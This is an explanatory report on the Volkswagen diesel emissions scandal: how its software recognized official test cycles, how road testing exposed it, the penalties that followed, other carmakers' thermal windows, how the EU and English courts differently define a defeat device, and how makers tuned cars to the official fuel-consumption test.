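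The authorities and technical services denied that this compromised their independence, and the Commission said it had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest. Manufacturers also chose authorities for other reasons, such as location, language and speed. In many regulated industries in Europe, companies pay for the approval of their own products. The fees plausibly explain why technical services did no more than the law required, but they cannot explain why the Commission, which did not depend on them, ignored the 2012 e-mail.

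The belief that a better test would solve the problem explains more of the Commission's conduct. Most experts blamed the gap between test and on-road emissions on the NEDC, which was old and undemanding, and on makers who tuned their cars to it. If that fully explained the gap, investigating individual cars would have revealed nothing new, and replacing the test was the obvious remedy. Legislators had taken a similar view in 2007. They gave priority to cutting soot quickly, kept the old cycle and told the Commission to revise it if it no longer reflected real driving.

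A new test for future models does not affect cars already on the road, and each year of delay added more of them. Because officials believed the test was flawed, they could also blame it for any odd result. If a car was clean only at 20 to 30 °C, they could see that as another flaw in the test, even if the car also broke the law.

Commission representatives also said they had not extended the stricter disclosure rules for trucks to cars because they thought defeat devices for cars would be too expensive to develop. This was a poor assumption by the time of Euro 5, when changing a few calibration values could be enough. Without a disclosure requirement for cars, no approval authority asked carmakers to describe their emission strategies.

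Governments pointed out that EU law did not define "normal use" and gave them no method for finding a defeat device. The Commission published guidance on such a method only in January 2017. But the law did not forbid extra tests, and Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands all ran them after September 2015, before they had that guidance. European Parliament (2017) notes that the committee nevertheless stopped short of blaming the former industry commissioner for enabling widespread cheating.

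## Volkswagen's test-recognition software and how it was found

American regulators asked Volkswagen to explain its emission software. In September 2015, the company admitted to them that its diesel cars recognized the official test, after giving other explanations for more than a year. European authorities never requested an explanation.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017 gives the fullest account of decisions inside Volkswagen. The company accepted the agreement's statement of facts as true and promised not to contradict it in public. The statement identifies managers only by letters, and most of them ranked below the management board, so it does not settle what the most senior executives knew.

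### An engine for American buyers

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a 2.0-litre diesel engine, the EA 189, for cars it would sell in the United States as "clean diesel". The strict American NOx limit would apply in full from model year 2007. Managers in engine development realized they could not design a diesel that met the limit and also attracted enough buyers.

The particulate filter was one obstacle, because the soot from exhaust recirculation wears it out. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general said Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although the company had to meet a standard of 120,000. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had a different problem with its larger 3.0-litre engine. Injecting enough urea on the road would have required either more frequent refills or a bigger tank, which would have left less room in the boot.

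These limits were commercial rather than physical. A BMW diesel with urea injection, also sold in the United States, later stayed at or below the NOx limit on most of the roads where researchers tested it. Volkswagen could have sold a more expensive or less convenient car, or held off selling diesels there for a while. Its managers instead chose software that ran the emission controls properly only during the test.

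The engineers borrowed the idea from Audi. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by e-mail that Audi's function was "pure" cycle beating and could "absolutely not be used" in its existing form for the American project. That autumn other engineers, backed by their supervisors, took their objections to the head of engine development. At a meeting in November he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. His successor approved the project again in October 2007, after a contentious meeting, knowing that the cars could not pass emissions tests without the software. The first of these cars went on sale as 2009 models.

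### How the engine computer recognized a test

Contag and colleagues reconstructed the software from firmware, the program stored in the engine computer, and from function sheets, the technical documents that describe it. The function sheets came from websites where car enthusiasts trade such files. The researchers could not be certain the sheets were genuine, but they checked that key parts matched the firmware.

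The function sheets call the test detector the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. Its output is 1 for a test and 0 for normal driving. When the engine starts, the program sets the value to 1 if the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Almost any start meets these conditions, so the program treats nearly every drive as a test until something rules that out. Too much time since the driver first pressed the accelerator or too many engine revolutions can rule it out. Versions from May 2007 onwards also check how far the car has travelled.

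The distance check works because a driving cycle fixes the car's speed at every second, which also fixes the distance it has covered by then. The computer starts a clock when the car first exceeds a set speed. For each stored test profile *i* it has a lower curve *L*ᵢ and an upper curve *U*ᵢ, and it compares them with the distance *d* driven by time *t*:

*L*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *d*(*t*) ≤ *U*ᵢ(*t*)

If the distance ever falls outside this band, the program rules out that profile for the rest of the drive. When it has ruled out every profile, it sets the value to 0. A car at a steady 70 mph covers the 11.04 miles of the FTP-75 in under ten minutes instead of 31, so it soon leaves the band for that cycle. A car stuck in traffic drops below the band.

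The bands were wide. In one version, the curves for the FTP-75 followed the cycle only to within 4.2 km. Wide bands made sense at first. If the program mistook a test for ordinary driving, the car could fail and Volkswagen could lose its certificate, but the opposite mistake only made the car run clean for longer than necessary.

The value then selects which calibration the engine uses. For example, it changes the amount of fuel in the small injections before the main one. It also selects a row in a table that helps set how much fresh air the engine takes in, and therefore how much exhaust it recirculates. In a function sheet from June 2005, only two parts of the engine software, both for fuel injection, used the acoustic condition. By March 2009, ten parts used it, including those for the particulate filter and smoke.

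The number of stored profiles grew from five in 2007 to seven in 2009. Some versions also had bands that matched the later American test cycles for fast driving and for air conditioning.

### What 926 firmware images showed

Reading one program by hand takes a long time, so Contag and colleagues wrote a tool, CurveDiff, to look for the same logic in many programs. It searches for places where a program looks up two curves at the same point in time and checks whether a third value lies between the results. It then compares the curves with the official driving cycles. A carmaker would find it hard to give an innocent reason for checking whether a car is following one of these cycles.

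The researchers ran the tool on 926 firmware images, some from car enthusiasts and the others from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. The tool flagged 406 images, from more than a dozen models over eight years, as containing a potential defeat device. In at least 268 of these, the acoustic condition could affect exhaust recirculation, and in 247 the stored settings showed that it did.

CurveDiff flagged 44% of the images, but this does not estimate the share of Volkswagens that cheated, because the images were not a random sample of cars and several could belong to the same model. For most of the other engine functions, the researchers did not check automatically whether the detector changed anything. CurveDiff would also miss a device based on temperature or on a simple timer, such as the one the researchers found by hand in a Fiat, because it searches only for stored curves. The latest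 flagged images date from October 2016, so some of Volkswagen's software still contained the detection code a year after the company's admission, although that alone does not show that those cars were still cheating.

Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, wrote the code. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers had written any of it, and the documents describing the code carried Bosch's copyright. Volkswagen chose the settings, including the curves and the calibration for each mode, and so decided whether the detector had any effect. In one group of 2013 firmware images for the Amarok pickup truck, the function was present but deactivated.

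The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* of six Volkswagen managers alleges that in November 2006 an engineering company half owned by Volkswagen requested, on Volkswagen's behalf, a change to the acoustic function's code. A supplier could hardly overlook that curves of this shape described official tests, but the firmware is not evidence of what Bosch's staff believed a customer would do with them.

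### Cars that ran clean for too long

Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the American cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take for long.

In July 2012 the engineers explained their suspicion to two senior managers, one in engine development and one in quality management, using a document that showed how the software worked. Each manager told them to destroy the document. The engineers then looked for a way to make the detector more precise.

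They changed the software so that the car started in road mode instead of test mode, and switched to test mode only when it recognized a test. They also added a check for movement of the steering wheel. Some employees again expressed concern and asked for a decision from higher up. In April 2013, the manager then in charge of engine development approved the steering check. Volkswagen put the new function into new cars and later, in or around 2014, into existing ones during maintenance. It told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

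Contag and colleagues found the steering check in four firmware images, apparently released in December 2014. The curves in that month's images matched 17 test cycles or parts of cycles, more than in any other month. Curves that matched so many cycles probably also matched a lot of ordinary driving, which would explain why the engineers wanted a second sign of a test.

### A road study meant to show that diesels could be clean

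The study that led to Volkswagen's exposure began because the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low diesel emissions were feasible. The ICCT knew that European diesels emitted far too much NOx on the road, and it expected cars built for the stricter American limit to do better. In November 2012 it invited proposals for testing European diesels sold in the United States. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that West Virginia University offered a plan with several options for about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

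The researchers had planned to test cars near the university and in northern Florida, but they found suitable ones in southern California. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, let them use its laboratory there. West Virginia University (2019) says "serendipity played a major role".

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, report on three cars, which they identify only by letters. Carder and colleagues later named them as a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, a Volkswagen Passat with urea injection and a BMW with urea injection. Between March and May 2013 the researchers drove the cars with PEMS on five routes:

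- a highway in the Los Angeles area;
- downtown Los Angeles, including part of the route on which the American city cycle is based;
- hills between Ontario and Mount Baldy;
- downtown San Diego; and
- downtown San Francisco.

They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

| Car | NOx on the five road routes, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx in CARB's laboratory (FTP-75), as a share of the limit |
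|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 | about 50% |
| Passat | 5 to 20 | about 37% |
| BMW | at or below 1, except about 10 in the hills | not tested |

The laboratory results make the road results much harder to explain, because they show that both Volkswagens had working emission controls that could keep NOx well under the limit. A badly built or worn-out part was therefore not the cause. The researchers had also scanned all three cars for fault codes and found none. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, but the road tests began with warm ones. To check their portable instruments, the researchers ran them alongside CARB's equipment while the Passat was on the dynamometer.

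Driving conditions accounted for some of the variation in emissions. All the cars had their highest emissions in the hills, and the Passat averaged 6 times the limit on the long trip but fell below it on flat stretches with cruise control on. But hills cannot explain why the Volkswagens exceeded the limit many times over in city traffic while the BMW did not.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned that results from three cars might not apply to other diesels. But their comparison was stronger than most of the earlier European evidence because it covered the same cars on the road and in a regulator's laboratory. CARB could also block sales of Volkswagen's next models.

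### Eighteen months of false explanations

The researchers presented their results at a workshop in March 2014 and completed their report in May. Volkswagen understood the danger at once. According to the indictment, an employee noted in an e-mail that some presenters suspected the car recognized the dynamometer. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental office in Michigan, forwarded the e-mail, adding that only his office knew of the study and that it should stay that way for now.

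Engineers at Volkswagen's headquarters in Wolfsburg formed a task force. In April the task force presented a senior quality manager with the study and the fines per vehicle that the company might face if regulators found the software. Managers then decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate.

CARB, working with EPA, asked increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests. In October 2014 Volkswagen blamed the way the cars had been driven and various technical problems. In December it announced a voluntary recall, supposedly to correct the emissions. CARB continued to measure cars' emissions on the road from mid-April to June 2015. The indictment alleges that in May an employee who dealt with the regulators proposed misleading arguments to explain the new results, and that in June he was still asking for "good arguments".

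Regulators gained more leverage when they threatened not to certify the 2016 models. Schmidt met a CARB official in Michigan on 5 August 2015 and, according to the indictment, spoke of "irregularities" and "abnormalities". On 17 August he wrote that a colleague should not attend an upcoming meeting with CARB "so he would not have to consciously lie". The next day managers approved a script for that meeting, and the script still concealed the software.

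On 19 August, at CARB's offices in El Monte, a Volkswagen employee ignored the script and told the regulators that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer than on the road. On 3 September a senior manager formally admitted that the 2.0-litre cars had a defeat device, but falsely implied that he had not known about it before. EPA published its notice of violation on 18 September.

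Meanwhile, employees were destroying evidence. A company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check their files. Several engineers took this as advice to delete them. About 40 people at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, although the company later recovered many of them.

The admission about the 3.0-litre cars took longer. When the EPA made accusations about them on 2 November, Volkswagen denied having installed forbidden software. On 19 November Audi admitted that the cars had at least three undisclosed auxiliary devices and that one was a defeat device.

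### What exposed the software, and what had missed it

The road study exposed the gap, but it did not prove fraud. Cars in Europe had shown similar gaps for years, and officials there had blamed the test. In California, CARB kept testing and asking questions until Volkswagen ran out of plausible answers, and it had the power to withhold certification. Even then, an employee disclosed the deception before any regulator had found the code. CARB would have had no reason to ask without the road measurements, but if it had not persisted, the study might have become just another report of high diesel emissions.

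Neither the official test nor the laboratory retests of customers' cars could catch software that recognized the test cycles. On-board diagnostics monitor emission parts for faults and turn on a warning light when they detect one. CARB reviewed Volkswagen's diagnostic system for each application, but there was no fault to detect because the emission controls were working as the company intended.

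The requirement to disclose auxiliary devices did not expose the test-recognition software because Volkswagen lied. In March 2007 its staff met EPA and then CARB to describe the devices on the EA 189 and, according to the indictment, left out that software. Direct questions did not always expose it either. In January 2015 CARB refused to certify the 3.0-litre cars for 2016 until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem as the cars with smaller engines. Audi falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

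Volkswagen engineers objected in 2006 and again over the steering check. Both times, the objection reached managers who wanted the project to continue. None of the engineers is known to have gone to a regulator before August 2015.

### Penalties and convictions

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods with false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion for about 590,000 vehicles. Together, the penalties come to roughly $7,300 a vehicle, compared with $64 an engine in civil penalties under the 1998 truck settlement.

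Federal sentencing guidelines set a minimum criminal fine of $17.1 billion. Prosecutors took off about 20% for cooperation, then another $11 billion for what Volkswagen was already paying to customers and to a fund for reducing NOx.

Earlier American settlements had committed Volkswagen to $14.7 billion for the 2.0-litre cars and $1 billion for the 3.0-litre cars. With the penalties, the total comes to $20 billion, or about $34,000 a vehicle. Volkswagen has put the cost of the scandal worldwide at more than €30 billion. The 2017 settlement also required the company to test its cars on the road with PEMS and placed it under an independent monitor for up to three years.

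Few individuals went to prison. In 2017 a Detroit court sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months and Schmidt to seven years, after both pleaded guilty. The other five managers in the indictment were believed to be in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. In June 2023 a Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, a suspended sentence for fraud. In May 2025 a Braunschweig court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. Two received prison terms, the longer one four and a half years, and two received suspended sentences.

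## High diesel emissions at other carmakers and the legal dispute over what counts as cheating

After Volkswagen's admission in September 2015, Germany, Britain and France tested diesel cars from other makers. Many emitted far more NOx outside the official test than in it. British testers found no other maker using software like Volkswagen's. The makers said they had weakened the emission controls to protect the engine. Courts still disagree about whether this was legal. The EU Court of Justice and the English High Court now define a defeat device so differently that software banned in Germany can be lawful in England.

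### The national tests of 2016

*Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026) describes all three test programmes. It is Lady Justice Cockerill's judgment in the main English case, in which about 1.6 million people sued more than a dozen carmakers over their diesels.

Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves car models, began testing in late 2015 and published its results in May 2016. It ran the NEDC with changes, such as starting with a hot engine. Cars from every maker in the programme exceeded the limits on these altered cycles, even though a hot start should normally have made the NOx limit easier to meet.

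In April 2016, Britain's Department for Transport reported that it had looked for software that recognized the driving cycle and found none like Volkswagen's in other makers' cars. On the road, however, many of the cars far exceeded the emissions limits. The department also found that makers were varying exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) with temperature, in both older Euro 5 cars and the newest Euro 6 designs.

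In France, a commission under the environment minister, Ségolène Royal, reported in July 2016 that cars had exceeded the limits there too. To explain the excess, carmakers in France and Germany most often said they needed to protect components. In Britain they said recirculating exhaust at low temperatures left soot deposits.

The British result did not rule out every kind of test recognition, because a car can respond to a test's temperature or length without following its speed curve. Ten years later, Cockerill found that Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën had used such devices.

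A French criminal investigation suggests that, with different software settings, some diesel cars could have removed much of their excess NOx using their existing equipment. The court papers do not name the carmaker, but Cockerill infers that the cars were essentially the same type as Volkswagen's. Some emitted up to 3.6 times as much NOx as they had at approval. An expert estimated that if their EGR had worked on the road as it did in the test, they would have emitted about 50% less NOx, especially in towns, and only about 5% more of each of carbon monoxide, unburnt fuel and carbon dioxide.

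NOx harms health and helps form particles and ground-level ozone. According to Particle.news' *Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and PeugeotCitroën Face UK Trial*, the English claimants cited research estimating 124,000 premature deaths across the UK and the EU. This figure needs caution because it comes through one side in a lawsuit and a news aggregator. Such estimates also usually compare actual emissions with what cars would emit if they met the limits on the road. They therefore include deaths due to weak equipment and lawful tuning, and cannot show how many people illegal devices killed.

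### Thermal windows and timers

The most common strategy was the thermal window, usually a temperature range outside which the software recirculated less exhaust. For example, a 2014 Mercedes E-Class in the English case reduced recirculation below 15 °C when the exhaust was bypassing its cooler. A later software update lowered that threshold to 0 °C. Both thresholds were below the temperatures of the official test, so neither affected the result. Some cars had similar windows for air pressure, which falls with altitude, or reduced recirculation at high engine speeds and loads.

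A timer is simpler still. The NEDC lasts about 20 minutes, so software that weakens the emission controls somewhat later than that does not change the test result. Contag and colleagues found such a timer in the Fiat 500X, where it reduced how often the engine emptied its NOx trap. Engine protection is a poor explanation for a timer, because the software can measure the temperature or estimate the soot if either could damage a part.

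In a 2012 M-Class, Mercedes used a less obvious method that it called a noise correction. The software reduced EGR based on several signals, including the oil temperature when the engine started and the highest oil temperature since then. Once triggered, the correction stayed on for the rest of the drive. Testers ran the NEDC but briefly switched the engine off and on just before the final, faster part. The car emitted 43% more NOx over the whole cycle than in the uninterrupted test. Repeated runs of the slower part differed by only about 8%, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Mercedes's expert accepted that the correction had contributed, although he thought other changes in the warm engine had too.

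### Whether the engines needed protection

The carmakers could cite real technical problems. Renault recorded about 6,000 EGR incidents a month between August 2003 and August 2007, and a third of its serious engine-damage incidents involved a loss of power, which is dangerous when overtaking. A journalist's car caught fire during the 2007 Tour de France because of a clogged particulate filter, though it turned out to need only a modest repair and a new air duct. Cockerill had no doubt that these failures gravely concerned Renault and influenced its plans for Euro 5 and Euro 6.

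Mercedes argued that too much exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) makes combustion unstable in cold air. Ford listed sticking valves, failed coolers and fires as risks. Engineering experts on both sides of the Ford and Peugeot-Citroën cases agreed that some reduction in EGR was acceptable at high altitude, where the air contains less oxygen.

But the makers' later updates weakened this defence. All the main defendants greatly widened the conditions for high EGR in some of their cars, without changing the approval factors that allow for ageing parts and for the extra emissions when the filter burns itself clean. The claimants argued that the supposed risks must therefore have been small. The updates suggest that the original conditions were narrower than the hardware required, though they don't prove that engineers knew the risks were small when they designed the cars.

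The claimants alleged instead that Mercedes had a commercial motive, which was to save fuel, avoid extra AdBlue refills and keep its cars quiet and responsive. A maker could have had both motives, since a setting that reduces soot can also save fuel.

Cockerill concluded that the makers' justifications would largely have failed on the evidence before her if she had adopted a broader definition of a defeat device. The makers therefore won in England mostly because of her narrower definition, and their argument that their engines needed protection contributed little.

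### The EU Court's reading

The Court of Justice decided its first case on these devices, C-693/18, in December 2020. It concerned the French cars that recirculated more exhaust when they detected the approval test. The Court held that such software is a defeat device even if the emission controls also occasionally work fully on the road. It interpreted the engine-protection exception strictly, holding that clogging and ageing do not count as accident or damage because they are foreseeable. To use the exception, a carmaker must show an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving the car.

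In C-128/20, decided in 2022, the Court held that an emission strategy was a defeat device without requiring that it recognize a test. The strategy, used in a Volkswagen with the same type of engine, the EA 189, met the limits only between 15 and 33 °C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. The Court compared these conditions with usual driving conditions in the EU. It also held that a device that operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions cannot qualify for the exception, whatever the maker's reason. The maker must also show that, when the authority approved the car, no other technical solution could have avoided the danger.

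Later rulings made the ban stricter and helped buyers to enforce it:

- In C-873/19, Volkswagen's repair for its test-recognition software had itself left a thermal window. The Court held that even a 15% reduction in EGR counts, and that high research costs or more frequent maintenance cannot justify one.
- In C-100/21, a case about a Mercedes, the Court held that buyers must be able to claim compensation from a maker that installed a prohibited device intentionally or negligently.
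- In C-666/23, decided in 2025, the Court applied the same rules to devices added by software updates. It also held that a maker cannot avoid compensation by pleading an unavoidable error because an authority had approved the car.

Under these rulings an ordinary thermal window is likely to be illegal if it reduces EGR in common European weather.

### The English High Court's reading

Only C-693/18 was binding on Cockerill, because the Court of Justice decided the other cases after the UK's transition out of the EU ended. She read C-693/18 as concerning a device that recognized the test, and she agreed that such a device was a defeat device. She was therefore free to reject the wider approach of C-128/20.

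The trial covered 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The claimants alleged roughly 40 different devices and said that about seven of them recognized the test, but did not claim that any was the same as Volkswagen's. The claimants' argument implied that a car would break the law if it reduced EGR by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment or two at −10 °C. Cockerill thought this would make nearly every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel illegal. At the other extreme, some makers' arguments came close to allowing anything as long as the car passed the test.

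The parties agreed that the emission limits applied only during the NEDC test. A car that emitted ten times the limit on a motorway therefore did not break the law for that reason alone. The claimants had to show that it contained a prohibited device.

Cockerill defined a defeat device as one that "senses one or more parameters of the test (including its boundary)" and whose purpose is to make the emission controls work better when it senses a test than in other driving. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a press summary of the judgment, calls this a requirement of intention. But the definition depends on how the device "objectively operates", so a court can infer its purpose from the design without an incriminating e-mail.

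Two devices met this definition. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for the claimants, counts three affected vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns.

The Mercedes device made the engine warm up more slowly during the test. Normally, a wax thermostat lets coolant into the radiator only at about 95 °C. The car's software reduced EGR as the engine became hot, so the slower warm-up kept EGR high. The device checked air and oil temperatures and air pressure, and it ran on a timer that, at the temperatures permitted for the NEDC, lasted slightly longer than the test. Mercedes's engineering expert could not explain the device credibly. The company had already decided to remove it through a software update.

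The Peugeot-Citroën device split the main fuel injection into two parts. It switched on only when seven conditions were met, all of which coincided with the most demanding stretch of the NEDC's motorway section. A timer also limited its use. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a later judgment in the same litigation, Constable (2026) recounts that split injection ran for just one second in a road test. Cockerill accepted that the device's main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still found that the makers had designed it to bring the greatest benefit in the test.

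### What the broader reading would have changed

Cockerill also set out what she would have decided if her definition was wrong. According to Constable, one of the ten devices alleged at Mercedes would then have been prohibited, three of six at Peugeot-Citroën, four of eight at Renault and four of eight at Nissan. He lists none for Ford, although according to the High Court summary every lead maker's cars would have contained some. The claimants calculate that 12 of the 20 vehicles would have had a prohibited device, instead of three.

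The broader reading would have helped the claimants only on some points. Cockerill would have limited "normal" driving to temperatures of 3 to 30 °C, altitudes up to about 600 metres, and up to 95% of the vehicle's range of torque and engine speed. She also required claimants to prove, usually with test data, that a device had made the emission controls less effective. None of the methods for isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory, so many allegations would have failed for lack of proof.

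Her alternative findings are therefore still narrower than the EU rulings. The two courts differ on the exceptions as well as on the definition:

| Question | EU Court of Justice | English High Court |
|---|---|---|
| What makes something a defeat device? | It weakens the emission controls in normal driving | It senses the test and has the purpose of making the controls work better in it |
| Must it protect the engine and also keep the car safe? | Yes, both | No, either is enough |
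| Do the EGR valve and particulate filter count as part of the engine? | No | Yes |
| Can the exception cover a device that works for most of the year? | No | Yes |
| Must there be no other technical solution? | Yes | Not strictly, but the maker has to meet a fairly high standard |

*"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance, says that Cockerill declined to follow C-128/20 because she thought it rested on a factual error by the referring court and had material flaws in its legal reasoning. She noted in her judgment that the Court of Justice had described the same emission control both as falling gradually to zero and as switching off outside the window. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers that represented Peugeot-Citroën, adds that she considered the English court better placed to decide because it had heard far more factual and expert evidence.

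Leigh Day overstated the effect on new cars when it objected that Britain would become the only significant place in Europe where carmakers were free to build and sell cars with such devices. The case concerned vehicles made between about 2012 and 2017, and the tests for new models have since changed considerably.

### Applying both readings to a thermal window

A diesel car that recirculates exhaust fully only when the outside temperature is between 15 and 33 °C will recirculate less of it when its owner drives to work at 8 °C.

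Under the EU's reading of the law, the software is a defeat device because it senses temperature and weakens the emission controls in ordinary weather. The carmaker then has to justify it and will probably lose, because preventing gradual clogging of the exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) valve is not a sufficient reason, and the exception is unavailable if the controls are weakened for most of the year.

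The English reading leads to the opposite result unless the claimant can show a connection with the test. Temperature is one of the test's parameters, but the software must also be intended to make the car perform better during the test. If the maker chose 15 °C because soot builds up in colder air, the window is not a defeat device, and the maker does not need an exception.

The position of the temperature window can be evidence of its purpose. Under Cockerill's definition, a "boundary device", which follows the edge of the test conditions, can still be illegal. The Euro 5 car that the Joint Research Centre investigated in 2012, which met the limits only between 20 and 30 °C, would be a strong candidate. But a maker can weaken that evidence by making the window somewhat wider than the test range. Cockerill thought the windows on two Mercedes models matched the test range less closely than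 they first appeared to, because the cars' sensors measured air that had already warmed on its way to the engine.

Whether some of Renault's thermal windows counted as defeat devices depended on the definition. The claimants did not allege that the windows recognized the test, so they were lawful on Cockerill's reading. On her alternative reading, with the same measurements, the windows in two of the sample cars would have counted as defeat devices, with a proven loss of effectiveness.

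The narrow definition can also prohibit a device that the broader one would allow. The Mercedes cooling device was illegal under Cockerill's narrow definition because of its purpose. It would have been allowed under her broader alternative reading, because she was not persuaded that it had made the emission controls less effective in the sample car. That reading would, however, have prohibited the M-Class noise correction, which she found Mercedes had designed not to activate in the NEDC.

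Each definition has a practical drawback. Engine software changes the EGR rate constantly, often for good technical reasons. If every reduction in EGR outside the test counts as cheating, the ban becomes a general duty to keep emissions low on the road, even though the limits applied only in the laboratory. But if only software that recognizes the test counts, a maker can let emissions rise in cold weather as long as it does not tie the change too closely to the test.

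The regulation gives some support to the broader reading because it does not mention recognizing a test. Its exceptions also suggest that lawmakers expected the definition to cover some devices with honest purposes, since a device designed to improve test results would rarely be needed to protect an engine. However, the meaning of "for the purpose of" is open to dispute. Read literally, the phrase refers to the purpose of adjusting the emission controls, but Cockerill takes it to require a purpose connected with the test.

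### The appeal and the damages trial

Cockerill did hold, in the claimants' favour, that owners can claim damages directly from a maker if their car contains a prohibited device. But she rejected their argument that such a device automatically breaches the contract of sale, and proving a breach would need fuller evidence.

In July 2026 the claimants asked the court to pause the damages trial while they sought to appeal. Constable paused it for the other lead makers but not for Mercedes, whose trial was listed to start on 26 October. Brick Court Chambers' *Court refuses claimants' application to stay the NOx emissions litigation against Mercedes* (2026) puts the number of Mercedes claimants at about 450,000. The claimants contend that at least half of the Mercedes cars in the litigation had the cooling device, so a finding about one sample car could affect many people.

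Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that on 8 October Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal, though they could still apply directly to the Court of Appeal. After the July judgment, Mercedes and Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Citroën, were also considering appeals against the findings that went against them.

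In the damages dispute, the claimants argue that cars with a prohibited device were worth far less at purchase than cars without one. The makers reply that owners had full use of their cars and that updates removed the devices. According to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*, Mercedes has told a London court that drivers suffered no loss. The free update and the lack of a proven effect on NOx in the sample car may help that argument, but neither establishes what a buyer with full knowledge of the device would have paid.

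## Tuning cars to the official fuel consumption test

The diesel cases involved switches and software that weakened the emission controls. A carmaker can also improve an official result without them, by choosing and preparing the car to suit the known test conditions. In Europe this practice, called test-cycle optimization, lowered the official figures for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2), which a car emits in proportion to the fuel it burns.

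Carmakers benefited from low official CO2 figures. Many European governments tax cars by these figures, and in 2009 the EU set mandatory limits on the average for each maker's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. The figures came from the NEDC, the laboratory test also used for NOx, and its procedure left makers some freedom at nearly every step.

### Measuring resistance on a track

Before a car goes onto the rollers, the laboratory needs to know how strongly they should resist the wheels. The maker finds out with a coast-down run. A driver takes the car up to speed on a test track, puts it in neutral and lets it roll. As ICCT's *Official vs. real-world road load in EU vehicle testing* (2016) explains, engineers record how long the car takes to slow from each speed to the next and work out the resisting force from its mass:

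*F* = *M* × Δ*v* / Δ*t*

If a 1,500 kg car takes 10 seconds to slow from 85 to 75 km/h, air and rolling resistance together come to about 417 newtons. If it takes 11 seconds, they come to 379 newtons, 9% less. The rollers will then resist the car that much less at this speed, so it will burn less fuel in the test.

Makers could make a car roll for longer by choosing a good track. *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions* (Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission, reports that test tracks were advertised for their low rolling resistance and that the NEDC rules let makers benefit from a sloping track. Makers could also fit tyres with low rolling resistance and adjust the wheel alignment; an earlier TNO study described both options. Buyers often drive on other tyres and always on rougher roads. The 2016 study estimates that, for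 the same weight, rolling resistance is more than a third higher in real driving than in the official tests.

### Preparing the car for the laboratory

The maker tested one car, very often a light one, for a whole family of versions. Buyers then add optional equipment, passengers and luggage. A heavier car needs more energy to accelerate and loses more energy in braking.

The maker could also charge the battery fully before the test, so that the alternator, which recharges it, took little power from the engine. The lights and air conditioning stayed off. Ligterink and colleagues estimate that a modern engine needs about 200 watts of electricity to run most economically, while a car on the road typically uses about 500.

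Temperature mattered because a cold engine burns extra fuel until it warms up. The maker could keep the car at the warm end of the permitted temperature range while it stood in the laboratory before the test. Ligterink and colleagues assume that the extra fuel depends on how far below about 67 °C the engine starts. On that assumption, starting at 30 °C instead of 20 °C saves about a fifth of the extra fuel.

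The NEDC's regular pattern helped carmakers choose gears. Ligterink and colleagues count only seven conditions that engineers had to optimize the engine for: five constant speeds and two rates of acceleration. Carmakers typically chose gear ratios that made the engine work much the same way at all five speeds. They could also program an automatic gearbox for the test's speed profile, which they knew in advance.

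The driver had to follow the test's speed profile only within a tolerance. A very skilled driver or a robot could use this leeway to brake more gently, saving about 3% of the energy lost in braking, though nobody knows how often carmakers did this.

After the test, the authority accepted the maker's declared CO2 value if the measured result was not much higher, so the maker could declare slightly less than the car had emitted.

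### How small allowances add up

Suppose a carmaker uses five allowances, each of which lowers the test result by 4%. Together they lower the official figure by about 18%, because 0.96⁵ is about 0.82. A car that would have emitted 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre is then rated at 122. Its owner will use about 23% more fuel than the official figure, because that percentage is calculated from the lower number. The 4% is only illustrative, and real allowances vary in size and partly overlap, but the example shows how several small distortions can combine into a large error.

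TNO's own laboratory tests show that carmakers began to use this freedom. Between 1996 and 2004, its results were sometimes above the official values and sometimes below them. In later tests they averaged 13 grams per kilometre above the official values, although TNO could repeat its tests to within about 3 grams. TNO (2016) reported a difference of 20 grams in another test programme. Ligterink and colleagues concluded that the official value had moved to the bottom of the range the procedure allowed.

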